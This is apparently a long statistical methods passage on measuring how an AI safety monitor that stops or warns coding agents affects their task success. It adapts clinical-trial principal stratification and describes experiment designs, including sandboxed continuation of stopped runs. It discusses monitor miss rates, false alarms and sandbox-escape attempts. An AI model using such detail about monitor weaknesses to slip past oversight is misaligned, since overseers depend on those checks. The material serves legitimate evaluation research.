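Some evaluators may find it easier to compare pairs of runs than to explain weights. Zehavi and Nevo (2021) set out four steps for this in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*. The evaluator first chooses features for which a version of principal ignorability is believable, then decides how to measure the distance between two runs. Next, they match each finished run in arm 1 with a similar finished run in arm 0. Under monotonicity, all finished runs in arm 1 are always-survivors. Finally, they compare the scores within pairs.

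Starting the matching from arm 1 keeps the mix of tasks that always-survivors have. If the evaluator instead found a partner for every finished run in arm 0, the pairs would include too many long tasks.

Matching on task length alone again gives plus 0.8. The 400 monitored runs on short tasks are matched with runs that succeed 77.8% of the time, and the 200 on long tasks with runs that succeed 37.1% of the time. Matching rests on the same assumption as weighting here, although it may look more concrete.

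With more features, exact matches become rare, so the evaluator has to accept near ones. Matching on the principal score alone can pair two very different tasks that have the same chance of being stopped. Zehavi and Nevo suggest requiring the scores to be close and then choosing the task with the most similar features.

AI evaluators have an advantage over doctors here because they can give the same task to both arms and match on it exactly. This controls for everything about the task, including features nobody thought to record, but not for differences between attempts at the same task. The attempts that the monitor would stop may be the ones going badly.

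### Finding a feature that changes the mix

Another approach is to let a and b differ and look for a second equation. Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, get it from what they call a substitution variable, a feature that is related to the strata but does not help predict the outcome once we know a person's stratum and other recorded features.

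For a coding agent, the feature could be an old error log in the task folder that lists the wrong file as the source of the error. The evaluator could put such a log in half the folders, chosen at random. An agent that acts on the log starts trying odd commands, which the monitor would stop, while an agent that ignores it works as it would have without it. The log then changes how many runs the monitor would stop, but not how well each kind of run does.

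| Task folder | Finished without the monitor | Succeeded without it | Finished with the monitor | Always-survivors among arm 0 finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading log | 400 | 260 (65%) | 350 | 87.5% |
| Misleading log | 400 | 220 (55%) | 250 | 62.5% |

These rows add up to the usual totals, but they now give two equations:

0.875a + 0.125b = 0.65

0.625a + 0.375b = 0.55

The solution is a = 0.70 and b = 0.30, so the SACE is minus 5, the true value.

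The answer is right only because the example satisfies the assumption. In practice, agents that see through the log might still lose time on it. Or the attempts in which the agent sees through it might be the more capable ones, which would make the always-survivors in the second row stronger than those in the first.

The success rate within each stratum has to be the same in both rows, so a variable that has no effect on the score can still be unsuitable. For example, a harmless file name that the monitor wrongly treats as dangerous can't affect the agent's score when there is no monitor. But it makes the monitor stop a different kind of run, so b no longer has the same value in both rows. Because the name doesn't affect the score, runs with and without it would both succeed 60% of the time in arm 0. Solving the two equations anyway would give a = b = 0.60 and a SACE of plus 5, the same as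 the naive comparison.

Wang and colleagues relax the requirement by letting the feature affect the score directly, as long as the effect is the same size in both strata and both arms. All finished runs in arm 1 are always-survivors, so the evaluator can measure how much the log lowers their success rate there and adjust for it in arm 0. A feature with three or more values can also reveal a false assumption, because the extra equations may be inconsistent with the others.

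The estimates can be very imprecise. Even if the evaluator knows the shares of always-survivors exactly, the standard error of the SACE in the log example is more than 4 points, compared with 2.6 for the naive comparison. The SACE's standard error would be much larger if the log changed those shares only slightly.

Wang and colleagues applied their method to a trial of two treatments for advanced prostate cancer in 487 men. An earlier analysis, which used quality of life at the start as the substitution variable, found that one treatment raised the quality of life of always-survivors by 7.01 points, with an interval of 1.81 to 13.64. Wang and colleagues used the same variable but also adjusted for age, race, type of prognosis, bone pain and general condition. Their estimate was 3.06 points (−15.15 to 22.60), or 2.73 (−3.97 to 10.83) with the relaxed assumption. Both intervals include zero,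 so the results no longer showed a clear benefit after adjustment for features that could affect both survival and quality of life. Their assumptions and estimation method also differed from those of the earlier analysis, so the added features may not explain the whole change. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) extends the idea to cases where some of those features are unrecorded, but warns that its own main assumption may also be strong.

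### Using what happened during the run

The transcript of a run's first ten commands probably predicts how the run will end better than anything known beforehand. Simply adjusting for such information can leave the comparison biased, as the smoking study in the first section showed. Tchetgen Tchetgen instead estimates how survival depends on smoking and on measures from an intermediate visit, and uses the result to weight the survivors.

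The method assumes monotonicity and requires the intermediate measures to include every cause of survival that is also related to the outcome. To collect these measures, an evaluator could save the state of each run after ten commands, including the number of failing tests and how much context the agent has used. The simplest version also requires every run to reach this checkpoint. If the monitor often stops agents within their first ten commands, the evaluator would need an earlier checkpoint, when there is less to record. A bad plan that the agent hasn't yet acted on may not show up at any checkpoint.

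Tchetgen Tchetgen also narrows the definition of an always-survivor. In the monitor example, a run counts only if it would finish with the monitor, without it, and in two imaginary mixtures of the arms. In one mixture, the monitor is on but the agent's work at the checkpoint is what it would have been without the monitor. Wang and colleagues object that the effect being estimated can then depend on which intermediate measures the researcher chooses. Two evaluators who saved different information at the checkpoint might estimate effects for different groups of runs.

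The group can also change with the length of the experiment. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) points out that the people who would survive to one follow-up visit in both arms need not be the same people who would survive to the next. If an evaluator scores an agent's work after 20 minutes and again after 60, a change in the SACE may be partly due to a change in the group.

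### Inferring the groups from the scores

If runs are scored on a scale, the scores in arm 0 might fall into two humps, one for always-survivors and one for the runs the monitor would stop. Fitting a mixture model means assuming a shape for each group's scores, usually a bell curve, and finding the two curves that together fit the data best. The average of the always-survivors' curve is then the missing a.

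This can't work for scores of 0 or 1 without further assumptions, because the data contain only one number, the 60% success rate. For scores on a scale, the assumed shape of their distribution supplies the missing information, but Ding and Lu warn that the results are sensitive to that shape. The usual way of fitting two bell curves can also fail, because one curve can shrink around a single score and appear to fit it infinitely well.

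AI scores are unlikely to form bell curves. A judge who marks work from 0 to 10 may give many zeros and tens. Even if the scores form two clear humps, the cause might be a mix of easy and hard tasks, and a mixture model would still label one hump "always-survivors". Such a model may be useful as a check on another method but would be a poor basis for the main result.

### Varying the assumption

Since the data can't determine how a and b differ, the evaluator can try a range of differences and report how the SACE changes. Let r be b divided by a. Then r = 1 means that the runs the monitor would stop do as well as always-survivors in arm 0, and r = 0.5 means that they succeed half as often. Putting b = ra into the first equation gives

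a = 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.25r)

| r | Always-survivors' success without the monitor | Success of runs the monitor would stop | SACE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53.3% | 80% | +11.7 |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | +5 |
| 0.69 | 65% | 45% | 0 |
| 0.43 (the truth) | 70% | 30% | −5 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 15% | −10 |
| 0 | 80% | 0% | −15 |

The tipping point is the value at which the conclusion changes, here 0.69. If the runs that the monitor would stop succeed less than about 70% as often as always-survivors, the monitor harms the work that gets through. Engineers can debate whether the relative success rate is that low more easily than they can debate principal ignorability.

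In general, the formula is

SACE = m₁ − m₀ / (q + (1 − q)r)

where m₁ and m₀ are the success rates of finished runs with and without the measure, and q is the share of always-survivors among arm 0's finishers. Taking r from 0 up to 2.14, where every run that the monitor would stop succeeds, gives the same range as the trimming bounds. Each value of r also has sampling error. At r = 0.43 the standard error is about 3 points, so a 95% interval is roughly minus 11 to plus 1.

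Ding and Lu use the same ratio, with the arms swapped, and apply it among people with the same features. Applying the ratio separately to short and long tasks moves the tipping point from 0.69 to 0.93. Reporting only the estimate of plus 0.8 would hide how fragile it is, since it would change sign if the runs that the monitor would stop were just 7% less likely to succeed than always-survivors on tasks of the same length.

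*A Simple Method for Principal Strata Effects* (Chiba and VanderWeele, 2011) also addresses the SACE through a sensitivity parameter. An evaluator could replace the ratio with d, the number of percentage points by which always-survivors outperform the runs that the monitor would stop. The SACE is then 5 − 0.25d. The tipping point is d = 20, and the true value of d in the example is 40. Using a difference is more convenient if the gap is about the same on every kind of task, but a ratio is more convenient if the gap grows with the success rate.

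### Using transcripts to defend a range

If an evaluator picks a range for r without evidence, readers may suspect that it was chosen to get a particular answer. Saved transcripts can provide that evidence.

The runs without the monitor have complete transcripts and scores, so the evaluator can run the monitor over these transcripts to see which runs it would have stopped. Suppose it flags 250 of the 800 finished runs, and 111 of those succeeded (44.4%). Of the other 550, 369 succeeded (67.1%). The ratio of the first success rate to the second is 0.66, which would put the SACE at about minus 0.5.

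This ratio is probably too close to 1. A live monitor would have sent warnings, and some agents would have changed course and finished, so some of the flagged runs are always-survivors. The monitor may also miss some runs offline that it would have stopped live. If these misclassifications are unrelated to success within each stratum, they mix the two groups and make them look more alike than they are. The evaluator could then defend 0.66 as the upper end of the range.

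The stopped runs in arm 1 can help raise the lower end of the range. Although they have no final score, the evaluator can run the task's tests on the software each agent had written when the monitor stopped it. Suppose the software already passed in 40 of the 200 runs that would have finished without the monitor. The evaluator can't identify those 200 exactly among the 260 stopped runs, but could exclude runs that had nearly used up their time. If those 40 agents would have succeeded without the monitor, b is at least 20%. Then a is at most 73.3%, r is at least 0.27, and the SACE is no lower than minus 8.3.

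Together, the two checks give a range for r of 0.27 to 0.66 and a SACE between minus 8.3 and minus 0.5. This SACE range is much narrower than the trimming bounds and excludes zero. It still depends on judgement, since an agent whose code passes halfway through can break it later, and the monitor's warnings may have affected the code before the stop. The evaluator should write down how they will choose the range for r before comparing the arms' scores, and include sampling error in the final interval.

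Reviewers who don't know the final scores can also read a sample of transcripts up to the point where the monitor intervened, or would have, and predict whether each run was going to succeed. The unmonitored runs finished, so the evaluator can measure the reviewers' accuracy on them before trusting their predictions for stopped runs.

### When the safety measure may also rescue runs

The weights, matches and values of r so far all rely on monotonicity. Without it, there would be unknown success rates in both arms.

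Zehavi and Nevo show that their matching estimate remains valid when some runs are rescued, provided that the ratio of rescued runs to always-survivors is the same for every kind of task and a stronger form of principal ignorability holds in both arms. A monitor that rescues one run for every ten always-survivors on short tasks would have to do the same on long ones. A constant ratio seems unlikely for a permission gate that mainly prevents disasters on database tasks.

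Ding and Lu instead let the researcher choose how many people the treatment affects in the unexpected direction, and repeat the analysis for different values. The observed survival rates limit which values are possible. Tong, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric principal stratification analysis beyond monotonicity*, replace this with an odds ratio that has no such limit:

θ = (share of always-survivors × share that never finish) / (share that finish only with the measure × share that finish only without it)

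If θ is 1, then among runs with the same features, whether a run would finish without the monitor is independent of whether it would finish with it. As θ grows, the same runs tend to finish in both arms. Monotonicity corresponds to an infinite θ and knowing which arm has the higher finishing rate. For a monitor, values well above 1 seem most plausible, because an easy task is easy in both arms.

In the example with short and long tasks, θ = 1 means that always-survivors are 72% of runs on short tasks and 28% on long ones, and that the monitor rescues 10% of all runs. Under principal ignorability, the estimated SACE is then plus 0.2, barely different from plus 0.8 under monotonicity, even though allowing 10% of runs to be rescued widened the bounds to minus 38 and plus 42. The estimate depends almost entirely on principal ignorability, which is false in this example. An estimate can stay stable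 when the evaluator relaxes one assumption and still be badly wrong because of another.

In simulations by Tong, Kahan and colleagues, wrongly assuming monotonicity often biased the results, while allowing for departures when monotonicity held did much less harm. They applied the method to a critical care trial of two active treatments, each of which might save patients the other would not. Comparing two monitors raises the same problem, since each may stop runs that the other lets through. The researchers' package for the statistical language R, PSor, implements the method.

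*The balanced survivor average causal effect* avoids assuming monotonicity by estimating a different effect. It compares equal fractions of the longest-surviving patients in each arm, so that the two groups are similar in how long they would survive. This makes sense for patients, because those who live longest are usually healthier. It would work poorly for coding agents, because a run may last longest when the agent isn't making progress.

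### How the estimators do in simulated trials

Researchers can check a SACE estimate against the true SACE only in a simulated trial, where they know the true value because they create both potential outcomes for each patient.

von Felten, Vanetta and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs*, based their simulations on a trial of the drug erythropoietin in very premature babies with bleeding in the brain. The outcome was a test of cognitive development at the age of two, and 19 of the trial's 121 babies had died before then. Each simulated trial had 500 babies, with about 84% surviving. The treatment raised, lowered or didn't change the test score, and separately raised, lowered or didn't change survival, which made nine scenarios.

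The researchers compared three methods. The first used only the babies with scores. The second, multiple imputation, filled in several plausible scores for each baby who died and averaged the results. The third estimated the SACE under a form of principal ignorability and the assumption that, among babies with the same features, survival with the treatment is unrelated to survival without it. Multiple imputation and the SACE estimator gave similar results, and both were much less biased than using only the babies with scores. Both also did fairly well when the researchers left out one of the relevant features.

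This is encouraging, but the simulation favoured the SACE estimator. Among babies with the same recorded features, score and survival varied only by chance and independently of each other, as the estimator assumes. Leaving out one feature breaks this assumption only to the extent that the others don't make up for it. In the monitor example, both stops and failures happen mainly because an attempt is going badly, which nobody records beforehand. Scores are also missing more often than in the simulation.

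Evaluators also shouldn't treat multiple imputation as interchangeable with the other method just because their results agreed. Imputation estimates the hypothetical effect if no baby had died, not the SACE. The two effects were equal here because each simulated trial gave the treatment the same average effect on every kind of baby. In an AI evaluation, they would differ if a monitor's warnings did more damage to struggling runs than to always-survivors.

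AI evaluators also need methods that account for repeated attempts at the same task. Trials that assign whole clinics or hospitals to a treatment are similar, because patients at the same place tend to resemble one another. Tong, Li and colleagues (2023) developed an estimator for such trials in *A Bayesian Approach for Estimating the Survivor Average Causal Effect* and reported low bias in simulations. An evaluator could treat each task as a clinic, but each clinic in those trials is in only one arm, while a task in an AI experiment usually appears in both.

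### Use in AI evaluations so far

A search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no evaluation of an AI safety measure that estimates a SACE. A single search could easily have missed one, and companies may have estimated one without publishing it.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate the tools and skills they give to AI agents, cites work on principal stratification and principal scores.

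The closest experiment the search found is *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), which randomises interventions at successive points within an agent's run. It estimates the effect of a single intervention in two ways, depending on whether later interventions continue at random or stop. It also estimates the gain from following a policy for when to intervene. The outcomes include success at customer service tasks and violations of safety rules. The design allows an intervention to change the number of later opportunities to intervene, but every run has a final outcome. If an intervention could end a run and leave its score undefined, the evaluator would again have to choose between counting that run as a failure and estimating an effect among always-survivors.

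## Designing the experiment so that less has to be assumed

Evaluators need most of the assumptions in the last two sections because they see each run in only one arm. Clinical trials can't avoid this problem, because a patient can't go back to the day before treatment and try the other drug. But an evaluator can run the same agent on the same task many times, copy a run halfway through and continue it both ways, record what a monitor would have done without letting it act, or override some of the monitor's stops. Each design replaces part of an assumption with data, but none removes every assumption.

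### Running every task several times in both arms

In the simplest design, the evaluator runs each of 200 tasks ten times with the monitor and ten times without it, then calculates each task's finishing rate in each arm. This takes 4,000 runs, twice as many as the original experiment.

Repeating runs is worthwhile even when every run finishes, because an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks in 12 configurations. The best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, so a single attempt per task could easily hide a 5-point effect or show one that doesn't exist. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token, didn't remove the variation.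 One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. Given five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Khatchadourian found that repeated runs of the same task often took different paths.

Repeated runs show how often a task finishes in each arm, but not which stratum a single run belongs to. Suppose a task finishes in 80% of runs without the monitor and 60% with it. The share of always-survivors still depends on how often a run that would finish in one arm would also finish in the other.

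| How luck in the two arms is related | Finish in both | Finish only without | Finish only with | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same attempts go well in both | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Luck in one arm is independent of luck in the other | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Attempts that go well in one go badly in the other, as far as possible | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Every row gives finishing rates of 80% and 60%, so more repeats can't show which row is right. Monotonicity holds only in the top row, so it is partly an assumption about luck, not just about what the monitor does.

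The range can be narrower when completion rates differ a lot between tasks. Suppose half the tasks always finish in both arms, while the other half finish 60% of the time without the monitor and 20% with it. The overall rates are still 80% and 60%, but every run on the first half is an always-survivor, so always-survivors now make up between 50% and 60% of all runs.

This helps only if the evaluator estimates the finishing rates accurately. With ten runs per arm, the standard error of an 80% finishing rate is almost 13 percentage points. This noise also makes the range look narrower than it is. On a hard task where there may be no always-survivors, chance can push their estimated minimum share above zero but not below it. Pooling similar tasks reduces the problem.

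Repeats also help evaluators find tasks that nearly always finish. If a task finishes 95% of the time in each arm, at least 90% of its runs are always-survivors, so comparing its finished runs is much safer. Wiedmann and colleagues similarly kept only configurations with at least three completed runs out of five. The evaluator should choose the tasks using half of the repeats and measure the effect on the other half, because some tasks will look reliable by luck. The result then applies only to reliable tasks, where the monitor may do less damage than elsewhere.

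### Copying a run when the monitor first acts

If the monitor's checks don't slow the agent down, a monitored run is the same as an unmonitored one until the monitor first sends a warning or stops the agent. The evaluator can therefore start the run once, save its state just before the monitor acts, and continue two copies from there. One copy gets the warning or stop and stays under the monitor, while the other continues without a monitor.

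Suppose the evaluator does this with 1,000 runs in the invented example, and the monitor acts in 460 of them.

| Runs | Finish without | Succeed without | Finish with | Succeed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 in which the monitor never acts | 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 460 that the evaluator copies | 400 | 180 | 200 | 90 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 480 | 600 | 390 |

The 540 runs in the top row don't need to be copied, because their results are the same in both arms. The evaluator has to do 1,000 runs and 460 extra continuations instead of 2,000 full runs.

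Suppose both copies finish in 200 of the copied pairs, with 120 successes without the monitor and 90 with it, a loss of 30. The 400 finished runs in which the monitor never acted are also always-survivors, which brings the total to 600. The SACE is therefore −30/600, or minus 5 percentage points.

Another pair of copies from the same state might end differently, so a cautious evaluator may prefer to use only the total number of runs that finish in each arm. Of the 460 copied runs, 400 finish without the monitor and 200 finish with it, so at least 140 must finish in both arms. Always-survivors therefore make up between 54% and 60% of all runs, compared with 40% to 60% when the arms use separate runs. Without assuming monotonicity, the bounds on the SACE narrow from minus 52.5 and plus 77.5 to minus 20.4 and plus 16.7.

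The evaluator can continue each saved state several times in each arm to find out how much the outcome depends on chance after the copy. Canale and Soulis (2026) used this design in *ReplayRCA* to test whether a second model could repair an agent's failed run by changing one action. They restored the run to the moment before that action, made the change, and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also replayed the original action and let the agent continue five times from there, then subtracted the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the changed action. Without the placebo, the second model would get credit whenever the agent recovered by itself. Before the main test, they replayed 143 recorded runs from an early point and dropped 40 because the original result didn't recur reliably enough. An evaluator measuring a monitor should keep such runs, because dropping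 them would restrict the result to runs whose endings were already nearly certain.

Copying an agent accurately is harder than copying its files. *DeltaBox* (2026) distinguishes the file system from the memory of running programs, and points out that some agent frameworks restore only the code repository. If the agent had a test server running when the monitor acted, the copy would start without it. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a training system that gives each attempt its own small virtual machine and saves the disk after every turn. The system doesn't save the machine's memory, so it restarts the tools and branches only from points where restarting them is acceptable.

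A run's state also includes its position in the program's sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved states in a test environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states they tried, but differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots hadn't recorded the random number position. Once they saved it too, every copy matched the original. The final grades had been the same throughout, so an evaluator who checked only the grades would have missed the fault.

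An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by restoring both copies from the same snapshot, rather than comparing a restored copy with the original run. Any flaw in the snapshot then affects both arms. The evaluator should still compare some restored, unmonitored copies with their originals, because a flawed snapshot could make the agent fail in both arms.

Saving an agent's state takes little time compared with running the agent. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured 4.4 seconds to save a coding agent's work and about 100 seconds to recover from a saved state and finish the task. But an evaluator can't copy a real customer who has already received an email, or an outside website that has already recorded a purchase. The design works only if the evaluator simulates such services or can restore them too.

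### Sharing random numbers between the arms

The two copies still differ by chance after they separate, because a program called a sampler uses random numbers to pick each token from the probabilities the language model calculates. The evaluator can give the sampler the same random numbers in both arms, either after a run is copied or from the start of two separate runs. A rule that links the random draws in two arms is called a coupling.

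Sharing the random numbers isn't enough to define the always-survivors. Suppose one uniform random number between 0 and 1 determines how a run ends, and the run finishes without the monitor if the number is below 0.8. With the monitor, the rule could be that the run finishes if the number is below 0.6, or that it finishes if the number is above 0.4. Either rule lets 60% of monitored runs finish, but always-survivors are 60% of runs under the first rule and 40% under the second.

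Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain that the same problem arises for text. Different samplers can pick tokens with identical probabilities and still disagree about what the model would have written after a change. The probabilities alone can't show which answer is right, so Chatzi and colleagues choose a sampler called Gumbel-Max. It picks

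token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + U(t)

where p(t) is the probability of token t and U(t) is a random number drawn separately for each token from a fixed distribution. To find out what the model would have written, they change the text and keep the U values. If the sampler picked A when A had a probability of 60% and B had 40%, it picks A again when the probabilities are 70% and 30%.

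This rule is sensible, but it is not the only possible one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such token-level counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely. They therefore tend to make the arms look alike. In a monitor experiment, this would usually mean more always-survivors.

The choice of coupling doesn't matter for average effects over all runs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that coupling changes how two models' outputs are paired but not how often either model gives each output. Suppose two models answer a question with two possible answers correctly 60% and 80% of the time. With independent draws, the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong in 12% of pairs. With the paper's coupling, this never happens. The average difference is 20 points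 in both cases. These are the same numbers as in the top two rows of the earlier table, with "correct" in place of "finishes".

Shared random numbers can also reduce the number of runs needed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare similar models with the same accuracy, but gained almost nothing when the models were very different. For the task with finishing rates of 80% and 60%, estimating the 20-point drop would take 60% fewer runs with the best possible coupling. An evaluator comparing a model before and after a small training change might benefit most, because the two versions still assign similar probabilities to most tokens.

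The savings will probably be smaller for long agent runs. Chatzi and colleagues changed the name of a ship's captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve and kept the random numbers the same. The story began the same way but then diverged. A monitor's warning changes the text much more than a name does. It also adds tokens, so the evaluator can't just reuse the seed and has to realign the random numbers after the warning. Outsiders often can't do this with a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over its sampler.

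Sharing random numbers is worthwhile for the comparison of all runs if the evaluator can do it. An evaluator who reports a SACE should state the coupling that defines the always-survivors and also show the result with independent draws. Akewar and Ranjan couldn't control the seed of their commercial coding agent, so they relied on repeated pairs of runs, as most evaluators will have to.

### Recording verdicts without acting on them

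An evaluator can run the monitor over transcripts from the unmonitored arm, as in the last section, or save its verdicts during those runs without showing them to the agent. Either way, the only extra computation is the calls to the monitor. Several monitors can judge the same runs, so differences between the monitors can't come from chance differences in how the agent behaved.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors in this way on 4,033 recorded agent runs. Its own monitor, also called StepSafe, looks at each proposed action and chooses whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. The paper counts an unsafe run as missed if the monitor failed to intervene before the harm became unavoidable, and it calls the share of safe runs that a monitor never flagged its "utility". The larger version of StepSafe missed 21.7% of unsafe runs and had a utility of 74.8%. AgentDoG,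 a monitor from another group, missed only 8.2% but had a utility of 41.3%.

These results show which monitors raise more false alarms, but the utility figure doesn't measure the share of tasks an agent would complete under the monitor. An unnecessary question might delay a safe run by only a few seconds, yet it can count against the monitor as much as a stop. An agent might respond to a warning by finding a safer way to do the task or by giving up. An unsafe agent might retry the harmful action in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. The recorded agents never saw the monitor's verdicts, so their transcripts can't show any of these reactions. During StepSafe's training, a replay ends as soon as the monitor asks a question or stops the run.

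Recorded verdicts are therefore reliable only up to the first time the monitor would have acted. If the monitor only stops runs, this is enough to determine how every run would have ended in both arms. If it also sends warnings, the evaluator can still use the record to estimate the share of runs in which the monitor would act and to choose where to copy runs.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed one document at a time from the lists that a search agent saw, then let the agent continue. A document's usefulness on a static measure didn't predict the effect of removing it, which is a reason to be careful even with small interventions. *StepGuard* (2026) goes further than StepSafe by testing its monitor on recorded runs and on live agents, where it can measure both harm and completed tasks.

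The monitor also has to judge each command before seeing what happens next. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a monitor that judged a model's reasoning step by step did worse than one that saw all of it at once, partly because every step was another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step, it will flag about 45% of safe 60-step runs. Canale and Soulis also found that GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs after reading the full transcript, but the weakest of five when it had to intervene live. Testing a monitor on complete transcripts could therefore badly overestimate how well it works during a run.

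### Letting a random share of stopped runs continue

The evaluator can override some stops to learn what would have happened after them. Each time the monitor stops a run, a computer randomly selects whether the run ends or continues in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. If the run continues, the agent doesn't see the stop message, and the monitor keeps sending warnings but can no longer stop the run.

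Suppose, to simplify the invented example, that the monitor stops exactly 200 runs, all of which would otherwise have finished, and the other 200 unfinished runs time out. The evaluator lets 40 of the 200 stopped runs continue. All 40 finish and 10 succeed. Each one stands for five stopped runs, so the evaluator estimates that 50 of the 200 would have succeeded. The success rate among finished runs in the monitored arm would then be

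(390 + 50) / 800 = 55%

against 60% without the monitor. The difference is minus 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points if the runs are independent. A 95% interval is roughly minus 10.7 to plus 0.7. Continuing all 200 stopped runs would reduce the standard error only to 2.5, so a sample of 40 gives most of the benefit.

This is the hypothetical estimand for a monitor that only sends warnings, restricted to the runs that finish. The comparison is fair only if the warnings don't change which runs finish. The evaluator can avoid that assumption by counting time-outs as failures, which gives the same minus 4 points as before, with a standard error of about 2.5.

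The minus 5 here equals the SACE in the original example only by coincidence, since it covers the 200 stopped runs as well as the always-survivors. The continued runs can also help estimate the SACE. One of the two unknowns in the previous section's equation was b, the success rate that the stopped runs would have had without the monitor. The continued runs succeeded 25% of the time under warnings. If the warnings didn't affect that rate, b is 25% and the SACE is minus 6.7 points. If the warnings lowered it by 5 points, b is 30% and the SACE is minus 5, the true value. The evaluator still has to assume monotonicity and judge the warnings' effect, but now has data for estimating b.

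Continuing a run is unsafe if the sandbox might not contain it. The evaluator shouldn't override a stop when the agent is trying to break out of the sandbox, has working passwords for real systems, or can contact real people. The stop should also stand when the output would be dangerous even if the agent stayed inside, such as a working attack on widely used software. The evaluator should write down these exceptions before the experiment.

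When some stopped runs can't be continued, the evaluator can still put bounds on the effect. Suppose 50 of the 200 stopped runs are too dangerous to continue, and a sample of the other 150 succeeds 25% of the time. Those 150 runs would add 37.5 successes, and the dangerous ones could add anything from 0 to 50. The monitored arm's success rate would be between 53.4% and 59.7%, so the effect would be between minus 6.6 and minus 0.3 points before sampling error. The evaluator shouldn't assume that the dangerous runs would have succeeded as often as the others, because an agent may take a dangerous shortcut precisely when the shortcut works.

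A sandbox can also change the result if the agent notices the move or lacks a service it needs. Running both arms in the same kind of sandbox from the start avoids this and removes the need to copy a run when it is stopped.

### Conditions for all four designs

These designs all need the model and the safety measure to stay the same throughout the experiment. The evaluator should specify an exact model version, because the provider can point a product name to a newer model, and should keep the monitor's prompt and threshold fixed. The agent's software and the grading program can also change the results, so the evaluator should record their versions in the ledger.

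Evaluators should mix runs from the two arms in random order instead of finishing one arm before starting the other. If all the monitored runs took place on a busy afternoon and the others overnight, slower servers could cause extra time-outs that look like an effect of the monitor. Akewar and Ranjan randomised the order within each pair of copied runs for a similar reason.

Runs also mustn't affect one another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry policies, timeouts and rate limits among the causes of different results on the same task. If both arms share a rate limit, the monitor's extra calls can slow down the unmonitored runs, so the comparison understates how much the monitor slows a run. Mixing the arms makes this more likely because they run at the same time, so each arm needs its own quota. Each run also needs its own files, accounts and memory, or an agent might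 find notes or half-finished code from an earlier attempt.

Finally, evaluators should write down how they will treat each way a run can end before they see any scores. When Canale and Soulis collected failed runs for their benchmark, they excluded 31 runs that had reached their step limit, but 26 of those had already completed the task. The rule made sense for finding failures that changing one action might fix. In a comparison of success rates, it would have removed 26 successes and only 5 failures. If a monitor's warnings made agents use more steps, the rule would also have removed more successes from the monitored arm.

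An evaluator who has to change the plan should disclose and date every change, and report the result under the original plan where possible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp added two conditions after seeing some of their results, and chose which conditions to treat as primary after seeing all the results. They disclosed both decisions, so readers can take them into account.

For the monitor experiment, the written rule could count stops and time-outs as failures in the main comparison and allow up to two reruns in either arm after an equipment fault. It could also give every stopped run a one-in-five chance of continuing unless a listed danger applies. It should fix the number of runs in advance so the evaluator can't stop the experiment as soon as the result looks good.

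## Separating what a safety measure stops from what it changes

The monitor in the invented example stops some runs and sends warnings that change how the agent works in others. Many safety measures combine stopping runs with other effects. A permission gate may delay every command it checks, and an agent that knows about the gate may become more cautious. An evaluator who can switch each effect on and off separately can find out which one reduces the agent's successful work.

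### Splitting the measure into two parts

Statisticians developed the theory for this with drugs in mind. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) considers breaking a treatment into components that doctors could assign separately. *Conditional separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to outcomes that exist only for survivors. Its main example is a chemotherapy drug that helps patients live longer by slowing the cancer but may also cause ulcers and diarrhoea. The paper considers how patients would feel on a modified drug that had the same effect on the cancer without those side effects.

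For the monitor, let A_Y be 1 if it sends warnings and 0 if it doesn't, and let A_S be 1 if it can stop runs and 0 if it can't. S(a_Y, a_S) is whether a run would finish under those settings, and Y(a_Y, a_S) is the score it would get. The split needs two conditions:

- Setting both switches to the same value has to reproduce the original experiment, so S(a, a) = S(a) and Y(a, a) = Y(a) for a = 0 and a = 1. This follows from what Stensrud and colleagues call the modified treatment assumption.
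- Warnings must never change whether a run finishes, so S(1, a_S) = S(0, a_S) whether or not the monitor can stop runs. Stensrud and colleagues call this A_Y partial isolation.

The conditional separable effect is then

CSE(a_S) = E[ Y(1, a_S) − Y(0, a_S) | S(a_S) = 1 ]

We can write S(a_S) with only one setting because warnings don't affect it. CSE(1) is the effect of the warnings on the score when the monitor can stop runs, averaged over the runs that finish under those conditions.

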